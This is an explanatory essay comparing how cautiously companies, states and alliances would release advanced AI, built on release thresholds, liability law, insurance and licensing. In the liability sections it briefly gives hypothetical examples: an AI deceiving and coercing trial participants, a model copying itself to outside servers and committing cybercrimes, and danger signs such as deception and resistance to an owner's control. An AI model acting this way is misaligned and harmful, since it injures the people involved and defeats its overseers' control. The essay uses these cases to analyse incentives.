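# Would a state or an alliance release advanced AI more cautiously than a company?

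## The claim and the four premises it needs

Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they largely decide for themselves when a system is ready for use. Many researchers, and some of the companies, think that more advanced systems could do catastrophic harm, either because someone uses them for an attack or because people lose control of them. A developer can lower that risk by testing a system for longer before anyone uses it. But testing costs money and gives rivals time to catch up, so how long a developer waits depends partly on what it stands to lose itself if the system fails.

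One argument in AI governance (the study of the laws and institutions that might control AI) starts from that last point. A company would bear only a small part of the losses from a catastrophe. A state, or an alliance of states, would bear much more and would therefore wait longer before releasing advanced AI. The argument concerns only how quickly and cautiously AI is released. A person could accept it and still oppose public ownership of AI because of its possible effects on, say, free speech or economic growth.

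### Terms

An external cost, or externality, is harm from a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. The usual example is the smoke a factory blows over its neighbours. A factory owner who had to pay the neighbours for the harm would internalise the cost, that is, bear it and so count it in the decision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" before it sold shares to the public. Those investors can lose what they paid for their shares, but most of the remaining damage would be an external cost.

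Deployment, or release, means putting an AI system to real use, whether by the public, selected customers, the armed forces or the staff of the organisation that built it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to its developer. They expect developers to use the most advanced systems this way first, for instance to automate AI research, and they note that many of their concerns would remain if governments took over the work. The wide definition matters for comparing owners. If a government kept a system off the market but gave it to its intelligence service, it would have released the system, but a count of public launches would miss this and make the government look more careful than it was.

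A state developer is a national government that owns or directs the project building the AI and decides on its release. Owning shares is not enough, because a government whose shares carried no vote would suffer if a release went wrong, but its losses would not affect the decision to release. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists lesser forms of state involvement, such as subsidies, procurement and small stakes without voting rights. Larger stakes are also under discussion, and Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, describes a plan by the US senator Bernie Sanders for the government to take 50% of the big AI companies.

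In an allied project, several governments fund and oversee the work, possibly with companies as partners or contractors. If the companies share the costs, work and returns with government, the arrangement is a public-private partnership.

### Belfield's version of the argument

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, has published the clearest version of the argument. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024, posted online in 2025) compares three possible sponsors of advanced AI. He reasons that if the cost of training a leading system grows to tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, universities and start-ups will no longer be able to afford it, and only large technology companies, national governments and a US-led alliance will. The alliance he describes is a public-private partnership between the United States, friendly democracies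 and the leading Western AI companies. He likens it to the programme that developed the F-35 fighter, in which allies shared costs under American leadership.

He then ranks the three on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | What Belfield means by it | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept the process as fair, and it spreads the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
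| Secure | The project can stop thieves from taking the system | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | No deployment until rigorous tests show the system to be safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | No harmful race that leads to shortcuts | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | Little risk of instability or violent conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Little risk that the deployer itself abuses the system | 2 | 3 | 1 |
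| Feasible | A sufficient chance of actually happening | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The row for "safe" comes very close to the question of who would release more cautiously. It ranks an allied project first, a national project second and companies last. These ranks are Belfield's judgements, not measurements, and they do not show how large the gaps between projects are. He writes that the field has no consensus on the matter and that he wants to contribute to the debate, not to settle it.

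Belfield gives two kinds of reasons for placing companies last. Competition, shareholders and finite cash reserves push them to develop and deploy quickly. They can also leave the risks and external costs of their systems to other people, whereas he thinks a state or an alliance has to internalise those risks and costs, so companies "may be less safe". He makes this second argument tentatively, in half a sentence, and offers no separate proof that governments do take the risks into account.

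He thinks the prospect of national advantage would give a national project incentives to deploy quickly too. Other states might respond by racing, which would lead to shortcuts on security or safety, so he ranks the national project last in the row for "non-adversarial", behind the companies. If a race between states is worse than a race between companies, rivalry could cancel out the caution that a national project gains from bearing more of the harm.

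The allied project ranks first mostly for reasons other than internalising harm. Belfield expects it to be safer because it would gather the largest training runs at one site, include several decision-makers and hold a clear lead over its adversaries. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, since he thinks the US government would probably take the final decisions and only consult allies and companies. He expects the allies' ability to object or withdraw to restrain Washington, but because they would have no vote, Washington would only partly internalise harm to them.

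Later evidence supports some of the pressures on companies that Belfield listed in 2024 better than others, and it supports competition well. In the opening paragraphs of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, warned that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and so make AI's risks more acute. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called that race "very real", while maintaining that his company had given up revenue for its mission at many points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's share prospectus to mean that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems come to improve their successors, and that it will not slow down alone.

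Shortage of cash looks less pressing, at least for Anthropic. Mowshowitz puts the company's cash at $131 billion, though against commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power. The evidence on shareholders is thin. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's price proves little, and a delay in training is not a delay in release, but the rise is surprising if shareholders are simply impatient.

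### The four premises

Competition, shareholders and finite cash all increase what a developer gains by moving fast, while internalising increases what it loses if the system fails. This greater loss would make a state or an alliance more cautious than a company only if four things are true.

1. **Companies bear little of the harm.** If lawsuits, insurance or the fear of ruin already made a company feel most of the cost of a catastrophe, a change of owner would add little.
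2. **States or alliances bear much more of it.** A state loses citizens, territory and tax revenue. Harm to people abroad stays external, unless their governments share in the decision or can make the state pay for it.
3. **The officials who decide act on that harm.** A state does not sign a release order. A minister, a general or an agency head does, and that person may have quite different things to gain and lose from the country as a whole.
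4. **No other pressure on states outweighs it.** A government may fear a foreign rival's AI more than it fears an accident with its own.

The argument needs all four premises. For example, evidence that a nuclear-scale accident would devastate a country shows how much harm the state would bear, but not whether officials would delay a launch because of that risk.

### One laboratory under two owners

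To isolate the claim, suppose that a laboratory has just trained a new model. The staff, the model, the test results and the rivals stay the same, and only who bears the loss from a catastrophe changes.

This simplified example uses invented figures. Releasing an AI now is worth $10 billion more to its owner than releasing it after six more months of testing, which would be certain to find and remove any dangerous fault. A catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage. One possible owner is a company worth $1 trillion, so it can lose no more than that. Another possible owner would bear the entire damage.

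Immediate release pays as long as the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the owner's own loss, comes to less than $10 billion. The highest probability at which the developer still gains from releasing now is its release threshold:

*release threshold = gain from releasing now ÷ loss that the developer itself bears*

The company's threshold is $10 billion divided by $1 trillion, or 1%. The other owner's is $10 billion divided by $100 trillion, or 0.01%. If the staff put the chance of catastrophe at 0.5%, the company releases the model and the other owner keeps testing, even though both have the same model and the same evidence.

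A real state differs from that second owner in ways that can raise its threshold to the company's. If only a quarter of the damage falls on the state's own people and property, its loss is $25 trillion and its threshold is 0.04%. If the responsible officials also give this loss a tenth of its proper weight, perhaps because they expect to leave office before any damage occurs, the threshold rises to 0.4%. If being first is also worth $25 billion to a government with a foreign rival, compared with $10 billion to the company, the threshold rises to 1%.

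The exact match is contrived. Under milder assumptions the state is still the more cautious owner, and under harsher ones it becomes the less cautious. A state's larger loss is therefore not enough to show that it would be more cautious. The result also depends on the officials' weighting and on the value of being first, both of which may change with the owner.

The experiment also excludes some features of public projects whose effects people easily mistake for the effect of bearing the loss. One is the merging of rivals. Combining all Western laboratories into one project would end the race between them, but so would one company buying the others. A government that took over four laboratories and left them competing would not get this benefit. Belfield's allied project could eventually get exclusive access to the newest AI chips, which would leave private developers to join it or work on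 smaller systems. Much of the patience he expects from the project comes from the lead over rivals that this access would help secure.

Bureaucracy can also delay a release. Belfield grants that his allied project would be more bureaucratic than private development, and he notes that the F-35 programme became notorious for running over budget and behind schedule. This slowness differs from caution, because a cautious owner given convincing proof that the model is safe would release it at once, while a bureaucratic one would still have to finish its procedures. Bureaucratic delay may give people time to find a fault by luck, but it does not lengthen as the danger grows, and it can hold up a repair as easily as a launch.

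Belfield assesses protection against theft separately and ranks the national project first on it. He reports that AI companies in 2024 fell short of the third of five security levels set out by the research organisation RAND, so they probably could not keep out criminal syndicates, let alone foreign intelligence services. Better security would prevent some catastrophes and help a project keep its lead, which might reduce the pressure to hurry. But a government could protect a model perfectly from theft and still deploy it without adequate tests.

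### Who disagrees in 2026

Public ownership of AI is now a political issue in the United States, but people debating it seldom discuss who would bear the harm from a catastrophe. In August 2026, Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies become public laboratories under democratic control, but only if they fail in the financial markets. They argue that both companies began with a promise of safety and that market incentives then came to control them. Under public ownership, they say, Congress could oversee the research more rigorously than investors do and could limit training according to its costs and benefits to the public.

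That last suggestion resembles internalising, since a public body would weigh costs that a company can ignore. But the costs Schneier and Sanders name are mainly resources and environmental damage, and they call the goal of replacing people with human-level AI "fanciful". Danger plays a larger part in Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Even Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that "it might be better" if building human-level AI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current path (Futurism, *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*).

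On the other side, Adam Thierer argued against full or partial government ownership in a June 2026 piece for R Street, a free-market think tank. He argues that government control would stifle innovation, reward firms with political connections, weaken the United States against its competitors and endanger free speech. He also expects nationalisation to bring extensive reviews and licensing. To that extent he agrees that a state would be slower, but he attributes the delay to bureaucracy rather than a better ability to recognise danger.

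Thierer describes the United States as engaged in a global race for AI leadership, and a government that sees its position this way has a strong reason to release early. He also recalls that the Trump administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. The officials acted to prevent a harm that the company would have left to others, but that harm was visible and local, and voters would have felt it at once. A small chance of a worldwide disaster has none of those qualities, so the steel plant is weak evidence that officials would delay an AI release to reduce that risk.

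## How much of a catastrophe a company would bear

Even if companies bear little of the harm from a catastrophe, as the first premise states, that alone would not make them reckless. A company releases too early only if its share of the benefit from an early release is larger than its share of the harm. If both shares were a hundredth, it would choose the same release date as someone who counted everyone's gains and losses.

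### The release threshold

As in the example of the laboratory with two owners, the release threshold is the developer's gain from releasing now divided by the loss it would itself bear in a catastrophe. The threshold applies to the increase in the probability of catastrophe from releasing now rather than waiting.

The example from here on uses round, invented numbers without a currency. An early release is worth 100 to the world, and the world would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, so the world's threshold is 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. A company captures only 5 of the 100, because most of the benefit goes to the people who use the system, and it can lose at most 10. Its threshold is 5 ÷ 10, or 50%. At any probability of catastrophe between 1% and 50%, the company gains from a release that makes the world worse off.

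The company's threshold is 50 times the world's because it captures 5% of the benefit but bears only 0.1% of the harm. Its threshold would fall to the world's 1% if it bore 5% of the harm, or 500, to match its share of the benefit. If it bore all 10,000 while still capturing a benefit of only 5, its threshold would fall to 0.05%, and it would hold back many systems that the world would be better off having.

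Courts already use a similar rule. As *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* explains, a risky choice is negligent under the judge Learned Hand's test if the burden of avoiding the risk is smaller than the possible loss multiplied by its probability. In the running example, the burden of waiting is 100 and the loss is 10,000, so a court applying the test would call any release with a risk above 1% negligent. Ford used this reasoning in the 1970s to defend leaving an $11 safety feature out of its Pinto cars. Fitting the feature to every car would have cost $137 million, which Ford said was more than society would have saved in avoided damage. Ford's argument at least counted losses to other people, which a company that looks only at its own accounts would leave out.

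### Why the loss stops at the company's assets

Limited liability protects the shareholders' other wealth, so once a company has paid out all its assets, its remaining victims get nothing. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause. The threat of a lawsuit gives such a company no reason to avoid the part of the harm that exceeds its assets.

The standard analysis is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell points out that someone who owns $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000. An electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions, because it can lose only the $100 million. In Shavell's model, a party that cares only about expected value and faces full liability engages in a risky activity when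 *b* > *x* + *p* × *y*, where *b* is the benefit, *x* the cost of precautions, *p* the probability of an accident and *y* the party's assets. The socially optimal condition uses the full loss instead of *y*. Without the cost of precautions, the party's condition is the release threshold with the company's assets as the harm borne.

Shavell also separates the decision to engage in an activity from the decision about how much care to take. For an AI developer, these are roughly whether to release and how much to test, and different liability rules affect them differently. Suppose a further test would cost the company 0.25 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 3% to 1%. The test would reduce the world's expected loss by 2% of 10,000, or 200. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The test would reduce the company's own expected loss by only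 2% of 10, or 0.2, which is less than the test costs, so the company skips it.

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If courts require this test, skipping it costs the company an expected 3% of 10, or 0.3, while running it costs 0.25 and removes the liability, so the company runs the test. Shavell proves more generally that a negligence rule can induce proper care in parties too poor for strict liability to do so. But the careful company can then release the system and leave the remaining 1% risk entirely to other people.

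The result also assumes that courts know which test to demand. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Their harmful actions may be hard to foresee. A developer could argue that it complied with voluntary standards, or that a user who jailbroke the system (got round its safeguards) broke the chain of causation. The article would accept the jailbreak defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise developers could build weak safeguards and blame whoever defeated them.

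Escaping blame is a different problem from being unable to pay, though Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, note that scholars had used the terms for the two interchangeably. When a company might do either, its expected loss is the amount it can pay multiplied by the chance that it is held liable. If victims in the running example had only an even chance of proving their case, the company's expected loss in a catastrophe would fall from 10 to 5 and its threshold would rise to 100%, so it would break even on releasing a system that was certain to fail.

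Courts can't hold a company liable for some of the harms it causes indirectly, because the chain of events is too long. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI then rushes to release a system that causes harm. He thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable. He adds that after a large enough disaster, there may be no working legal system in which to sue.

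Evidence from Texas suggests that firms respond to the cap that bankruptcy puts on their losses. A 2001 state law required oil and gas drillers to buy private insurance for damage beyond their own assets. According to the American Economic Association, insurers set premiums based on a driller's ability to cover environmental costs and its history of safe operation. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) found that the requirement substantially improved environmental outcomes among small firms and reduced their production, most of which moved to larger firms with better records. This is good evidence that bankruptcy protection had encouraged carelessness. It is weaker evidence that insurance would work as well for AI, because insurers can inspect a driller's history, while AI companies have no history of catastrophes to inspect.

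### Assets, fines and the size of the damage

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered which AI companies would be judgment-proof, or unable to pay in full, if they faced a $20 billion claim. He estimates that this is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. He thought the claim was extremely unlikely to bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. He thought it might well bankrupt many of the start-ups, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic.

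His figures are already out of date. He used a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic, which by late 2026 held more than twice that in cash. Its commitments for computing power exceed its cash, so not all of that money would be available to compensate victims, but a claim of $20 billion no longer seems to threaten the company's survival.

But a catastrophe could cost far more than $20 billion. Weil assumes an average harm of $1 trillion in his worked example. At $10 million per death, somewhat less than the figure US agencies use to assess safety rules, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion, not counting property damage. Neither an AI company nor its insurers could pay that much. Trout puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion.

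A company's owners can lose more than its victims can collect. Its market value includes the profits that investors expect, and a disaster could destroy that value without victims receiving anything. Trout criticises the simple judgment-proof model for leaving these profits out. Counting them matters for the largest companies. If a company worth $3 trillion lost everything in a $10 trillion disaster, its owners' loss would equal 30% of the damage, and the company would be at least as cautious as the world unless it captured more than 30% of the benefit. The running example, in which the company can lose only a thousandth of the total, therefore describes a $10 billion start-up much better than Alphabet. But the owners of such a large company would lose everything only if courts, regulators or customers ruined it, and the difficulties of proof make this uncertain.

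Fines add little to these sums. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for providers of general-purpose AI models. For a company with a turnover of $400 billion, the maximum is $12 billion, or 1.2% of the harm in Weil's example. A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule before anyone gets hurt, but a fine imposed after a catastrophe has bankrupted the company takes nothing more from its owners.

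Trout himself concludes that judgment-proofness is not the main thing distorting AI companies' decisions. He expects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who head OpenAI and xAI, would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash to cover a major accident. This is an appeal to intuition, but he also describes a mechanism. A start-up that burns through cash and falls behind its rivals may have to close or sell itself, and that danger is more vivid to its managers than a rare disaster. Suppose waiting would give the company in the running example a 40% chance of going under that releasing now would avoid. Releasing now would then save it an expected 4 on top of the 5 it already gains, raising its threshold from 50% to 90%. Making the company richer would lower the threshold only if its managers' fear of losing the race did not grow along with its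 assets.

### If the owners and staff would die too

Limited liability protects shareholders' houses and savings, but not their lives. If an AI system killed everyone, the owners and managers of the company that released it would die too, so they would bear the harm from this kind of catastrophe.

Suppose they value this loss at 1,000 in their own terms, instead of the 10 that a bankruptcy would cost them. The company's threshold falls to 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.5%, which is half the world's threshold. On these numbers the company is more cautious than the world would want, and the first premise fails.

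This result assumes that the harm to the world is 10,000, which may be too low for extinction. If the harm is 1,000,000, the world's threshold falls to 0.01% and the company is once again far too willing to release. The owners care about losing their own lives and probably their families' lives, but they don't feel the loss of eight billion strangers, or of the generations who would have come later, in the same way. So the risk that its owners would die with everyone else makes a company much more cautious than the risk of bankruptcy does, but perhaps still not cautious enough.

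If company leaders apply a threshold of 0.5%, their behaviour is also puzzling. Trout cites a 2023 estimate by Dario Amodei of a 10% to 25% chance that human-level AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", yet both men kept building. They may have thought the danger lay in later systems rather than the one they were about to release. They may also have valued the benefits far above the company's profit, since both have predicted enormous gains for medicine or science. Or they may have believed that their rivals would create the danger anyway, in which case only the risk added by their own release counts against the threshold. A developer who puts the overall danger at 10%, but thinks that staying out of the race would reduce it by only 0.3 percentage points, is below the threshold and goes ahead. Trout also suggests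 overconfidence, which he considers common in a young industry full of start-ups.

A change of owner would not obviously remove any of these motives. A minister in charge of a state project would die in the same catastrophe and could make the same excuses about rivals. The first premise is much stronger for disasters that are very large but survivable, such as an engineered pandemic that kills several million people. Most shareholders of the company responsible would survive and lose their shares but keep the rest of their wealth.

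### Customers and reputation

Companies also fear losing customers, but the effect of that fear depends on who an accident would hurt. Trout distinguishes accidents that harm a company's customers, such as an AI coding agent bringing down a client's computer systems, from accidents that harm third parties. His example of the second kind is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Buyers will pay for protection against the first kind, so a company that stops its models from inventing facts gains a large advantage over its rivals, but few buyers will pay extra to protect strangers from a rare disaster.

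Customers can be strict about security when they bear the losses themselves. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that decides how widely to use AI. Better AI makes the firm more productive, but if the firm also has to give it access to more data and more authority to act, a security breach does more damage. If breaches do enough damage, the firm does best to respond to better AI by using less of it. A developer selling to such firms would lose business by neglecting security. The model covers firms that use AI, not those that build it, and the firm counts only its own losses. When Choi adds harm to outsiders, restraint is best for society in a wider range of cases than it is for the firm.

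Trout finds some evidence that companies neglect dangers that customers don't pay them to prevent. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70% said that safety research should have a higher priority. When the question's examples included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the same share wanted more, but fewer wanted "much more". He infers that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. A change of wording is weak support for that conclusion, and the survey measured researchers' opinions, not companies' spending. He also cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or finished them only after release, and these are more direct evidence.

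A bad enough accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 damaged that of American nuclear power. The company at fault would bear only part of that damage, and its rivals would bear the rest. For the largest disasters, a damaged reputation would add nothing to the company's loss. The company in the running example can lose 10 in total, and if lawsuits have already taken all 10, it has no business left for customers to abandon. Reputation does more to discourage smaller failures that a company would survive.

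### Making companies pay without changing the owner

If companies are careless because they do not pay for the harm they cause, a government could make them pay without changing who owns them. There are several proposals for doing this.

Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts or legislatures to apply strict liability to leading AI developers. He explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already does so for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Negligence requires only established precautions, while strict liability would give companies a reason to look for new ones. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* agrees that strict liability gives those who create risks the best incentives, but gives a reason to keep negligence, which is that victims need to be careful too. That reason matters little here,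 since people can do almost nothing to protect themselves from a catastrophe that begins in someone else's laboratory. Even under strict liability, however, a company can lose no more than its assets, so strict liability on its own would leave the threshold in the running example at 50%.

Weil would get past the cap by charging companies for near misses. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces 100 people into taking part, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The ordinary damages come to $10 million. The court also finds that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected harm of $2 billion. Weil would add punitive damages of $20 million for each victim, so the company pays for the risk while it still has the money.

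The sum works only if using a dangerous system is sure to lead to such a lawsuit. If a small accident reveals the danger only one time in ten, a company facing a $2 billion award expects to pay $200 million. For the expected payment to reach $2 billion, the award would have to be $20 billion, about as much as Trout thinks insurers can cover. Weil accepts that his scheme fails where warning accidents are unlikely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* he also concedes that companies might learn to prevent the warning accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would therefore make punitive damages depend heavily on how closely the risk of catastrophe rises and falls with the risk of the kind of accident that occurred. That seems right in principle, but a jury would have to estimate something that specialists cannot yet measure. Weil replies that every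 policy on AI risk depends on some such estimate, and that a jury at least makes its own after seeing how the system failed.

Existing American law is also an obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to allow high multiples of the ordinary damages, while the award in Weil's example is 200 times as large. He thinks state courts could change these rules themselves, though legislation would be quicker and clearer.

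Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* offers a formula for damages in place of the jury's estimate. "Foom" is slang for an AI system that improves itself very quickly and escapes control. The formula is *D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*^*N*, where *H* is the harm to the victims and policymakers choose *M* and *F*. *N* is how many of eight danger signs contributed to the harm, including self-improvement, intentional deception, careless monitoring by the owner and resistance to the owner's control. If *M* + *H* is $100 million and *F* is 3, an accident with none of the signs costs the company $100 million. With four signs it costs $8.1 billion, and with all eight about $656 billion.

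With the formula, a jury doesn't have to guess the probability of extinction, but legislators have to guess instead when they choose *M* and *F*. Companies are also least able to pay the damages for the closest misses, so Hanson would require them to carry liability insurance as proof that they could pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considers this kind of disaster likely, said he could see the scheme helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

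Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong, because an insurer who thinks a system is dangerous will charge more. In the running example, the company has assets of 10. A policy covering a further 490 of harm, 49 times those assets, would lower the company's threshold to 1% if the insurer estimated the danger correctly. The insurance market is far too small to do this for the leading companies, since Anthropic's cash alone is several times the $20 billion that Trout gives as the limit of commercial cover. Trout adds that current policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure, and that nobody can commercially insure against extinction. He favours a law requiring the main developers to insure against catastrophes through one specialised insurer, ideally one that they own jointly. He has a professional interest in the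 idea because he works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although he states that it did not fund the research.

Insurance can even make a company less careful. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how careful their clients are, and to reduce it if they cannot. A fully insured company whose premium does not depend on its testing has no financial reason to test. To judge an AI company's care, an insurer would need access to its laboratory and enough expertise to understand what it saw there.

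Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither buy an affordable policy nor raise enough capital to insure itself could not release the model. He still held this position in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would combine strict liability, scaled insurance and punitive damages. An insurance requirement that can block a release starts to resemble a licence. A LessWrong reply to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, proposes cover of $10 billion to $100 billion for the most ambitious laboratories. Its author's first reaction to Hanson's scheme was that it amounted to a near-total ban.

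Requiring a licence could avoid the problem of limited assets. If a regulator refused permission for any release with more than a 1% chance of catastrophe, the company's own threshold would no longer matter. Shavell makes the same point about safety regulation in general, and adds that the threat of prison can deter people who have too few assets for liability to deter them. He also notes that regulation works only as well as the regulator understands the activity. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that AI regulators have limited expertise and access to information. They recommend starting with broad principles and close oversight of how companies apply them, then adding more detailed rules as regulators learn.

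Licensing is probably the remedy that could do the most about very large disasters, but it shares a weakness with state ownership because officials make the final decision. Officials who would release a state's own model too early because of a foreign rival or an approaching election might also license a company's model too early. Governments have also sometimes shielded companies from large losses. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what American nuclear operators would have to pay after an accident and left the public to bear the rest. Weil rejects the Act as a model for AI because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody yet knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe.

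Lawsuits and insurance also constrain a government less than a company. Weil notes that private-law remedies start to fail if a state nationalises AI. A state can often rely on sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue it without its consent, so a government that took over an AI company could free the developer from the threat of lawsuits. Any extra caution would have to come from the prospect of harm to the state itself.

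## How much of a catastrophe a state or an alliance would bear

A company can lose no more than its assets, while a state can lose lives, output and territory until the country has nothing left. The state's losses mostly exclude harm to foreigners.

### Shares of the world

A country's share of the harm from a worldwide catastrophe depends on what the catastrophe destroys. The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people and 26% of its economic output, or 15% after adjusting for price differences. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) uses these shares to argue that a nationalised American project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, or roughly AI that can do most kinds of work as well as people) would exclude most of humanity from ownership and influence. The same shares give a first estimate of how much harm the United States would bear. If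 a pandemic killed the same fraction of people in every country, about 4% of the dead would be American. The United States would bear about a quarter of the lost output if every economy shrank by the same fraction.

An alliance would bear more of a catastrophe than a single state. Belfield names the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia as possible members. William MacAskill, a philosopher who works on AGI governance, proposes a narrower group in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which are essential to making advanced chips. Neither proposal gives the members' combined shares, but they can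 be roughly estimated from rounded national statistics.

| Project | Share of world population | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 4.2% | 26% |
| MacAskill's nine founders | about 9% | about 43% |
| Belfield's alliance, with the whole EU | about 14% | about 55% |

If the harm were spread evenly, even the larger alliance would bear only a seventh of the deaths, though it would bear more than half of the economic loss because its members are rich. The harm from a real catastrophe would probably be uneven. An attack on computer networks might do the most damage in rich countries, while a pandemic might kill the most people where there are few hospitals.

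### A state and an alliance in the running example

Suppose that in the running example a state captures 40 of the benefit and bears 2,500 of the harm. That is a quarter of the harm, close to the American share of world output. Suppose an alliance captures 60 of the benefit and bears 5,000 of the harm. Their release thresholds compare with those of the company and the world as follows.

| Who decides | Gain from releasing now | Loss in a catastrophe | Release threshold |
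|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| State | 40 | 2,500 | 1.6% |
| Alliance | 60 | 5,000 | 1.2% |
| The whole world | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

Almost all of the added caution comes from moving the decision from a company to a state. The state would still release systems with a risk between 1% and 1.6%, even though the world would be better off if it held them back. The alliance would hold back some of these systems.

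These thresholds are based on shares of output. If the harm were deaths spread evenly across the world's population, the United States would bear 4.2% of it, or 420, and its threshold would be 9.5%. Belfield's alliance would bear about 1,400 and have a threshold of 4.3%. Both would still be far more cautious than the company, but the state would accept nearly ten times the risk that the world should accept. The state's threshold therefore depends much more on whether the catastrophe destroys wealth or lives than on whether the state has allies.

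### What a state would lose by waiting

States take into account the benefits that a release brings to others, as well as the harms, and those benefits are a reason to release sooner. A company gains what its customers pay. A government that cares about its country would also count the growth of other industries, the extra tax revenue, the lives that better medicine might save, and the value customers get beyond what they pay.

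It would count military strength too. Bostrom expects highly capable AI to help with military planning, logistics, drones, weapons research and cyber operations, even if nobody designed it for war. He adds that very rapid growth could itself upset the balance between countries, since a large enough economic lead tends to become a military one. (The value of getting there before a rival would come on top of this.)

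Holding a system back could also hurt savers. Belfield notes that technology companies make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that much of this value depends on AI. He argues from this that no American government would want to stop companies from profiting from AI. A government that feared a stock market crash would dislike a long delay for the same reason.

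In the running example, the state stands to gain eight times as much from an early release as the company. If the state bore the same 2,500 of harm but gained only 5, as the company does, its threshold would be 0.2%. Its other gains raise the threshold to 1.6%.

This can even make the state less cautious than a company. In the example, the $3 trillion company that stood to lose 30% of the damage from a disaster would bear 3,000 of it. If the company captured 5 of the benefit, its threshold would be 0.17%, and a state that took it over would accept almost ten times as much risk. The takeover would not slow the release, though it might well be an improvement, because the company would be too cautious for the world's good. Few companies are that large, and even those might not bear the full loss.

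### Counting only domestic harm: carbon emissions

Greenhouse gases spread through the atmosphere, so a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it. American agencies weigh that damage against the cost of new rules using the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the long-term harm from emitting one more tonne. In 2010 a federal working group set the first government-wide estimates, which counted harm worldwide. President Trump disbanded the group and withdrew its estimates by executive order in March 2017, and agencies then counted only the harm within the United States.

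*Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives the estimated cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 as $50 counting worldwide harm and $7 counting only domestic harm. Both figures are in 2018 dollars and use a discount rate of 3%, the yearly rate at which future harm is marked down. For a tonne emitted in 2050, the figures were $82 and $11.

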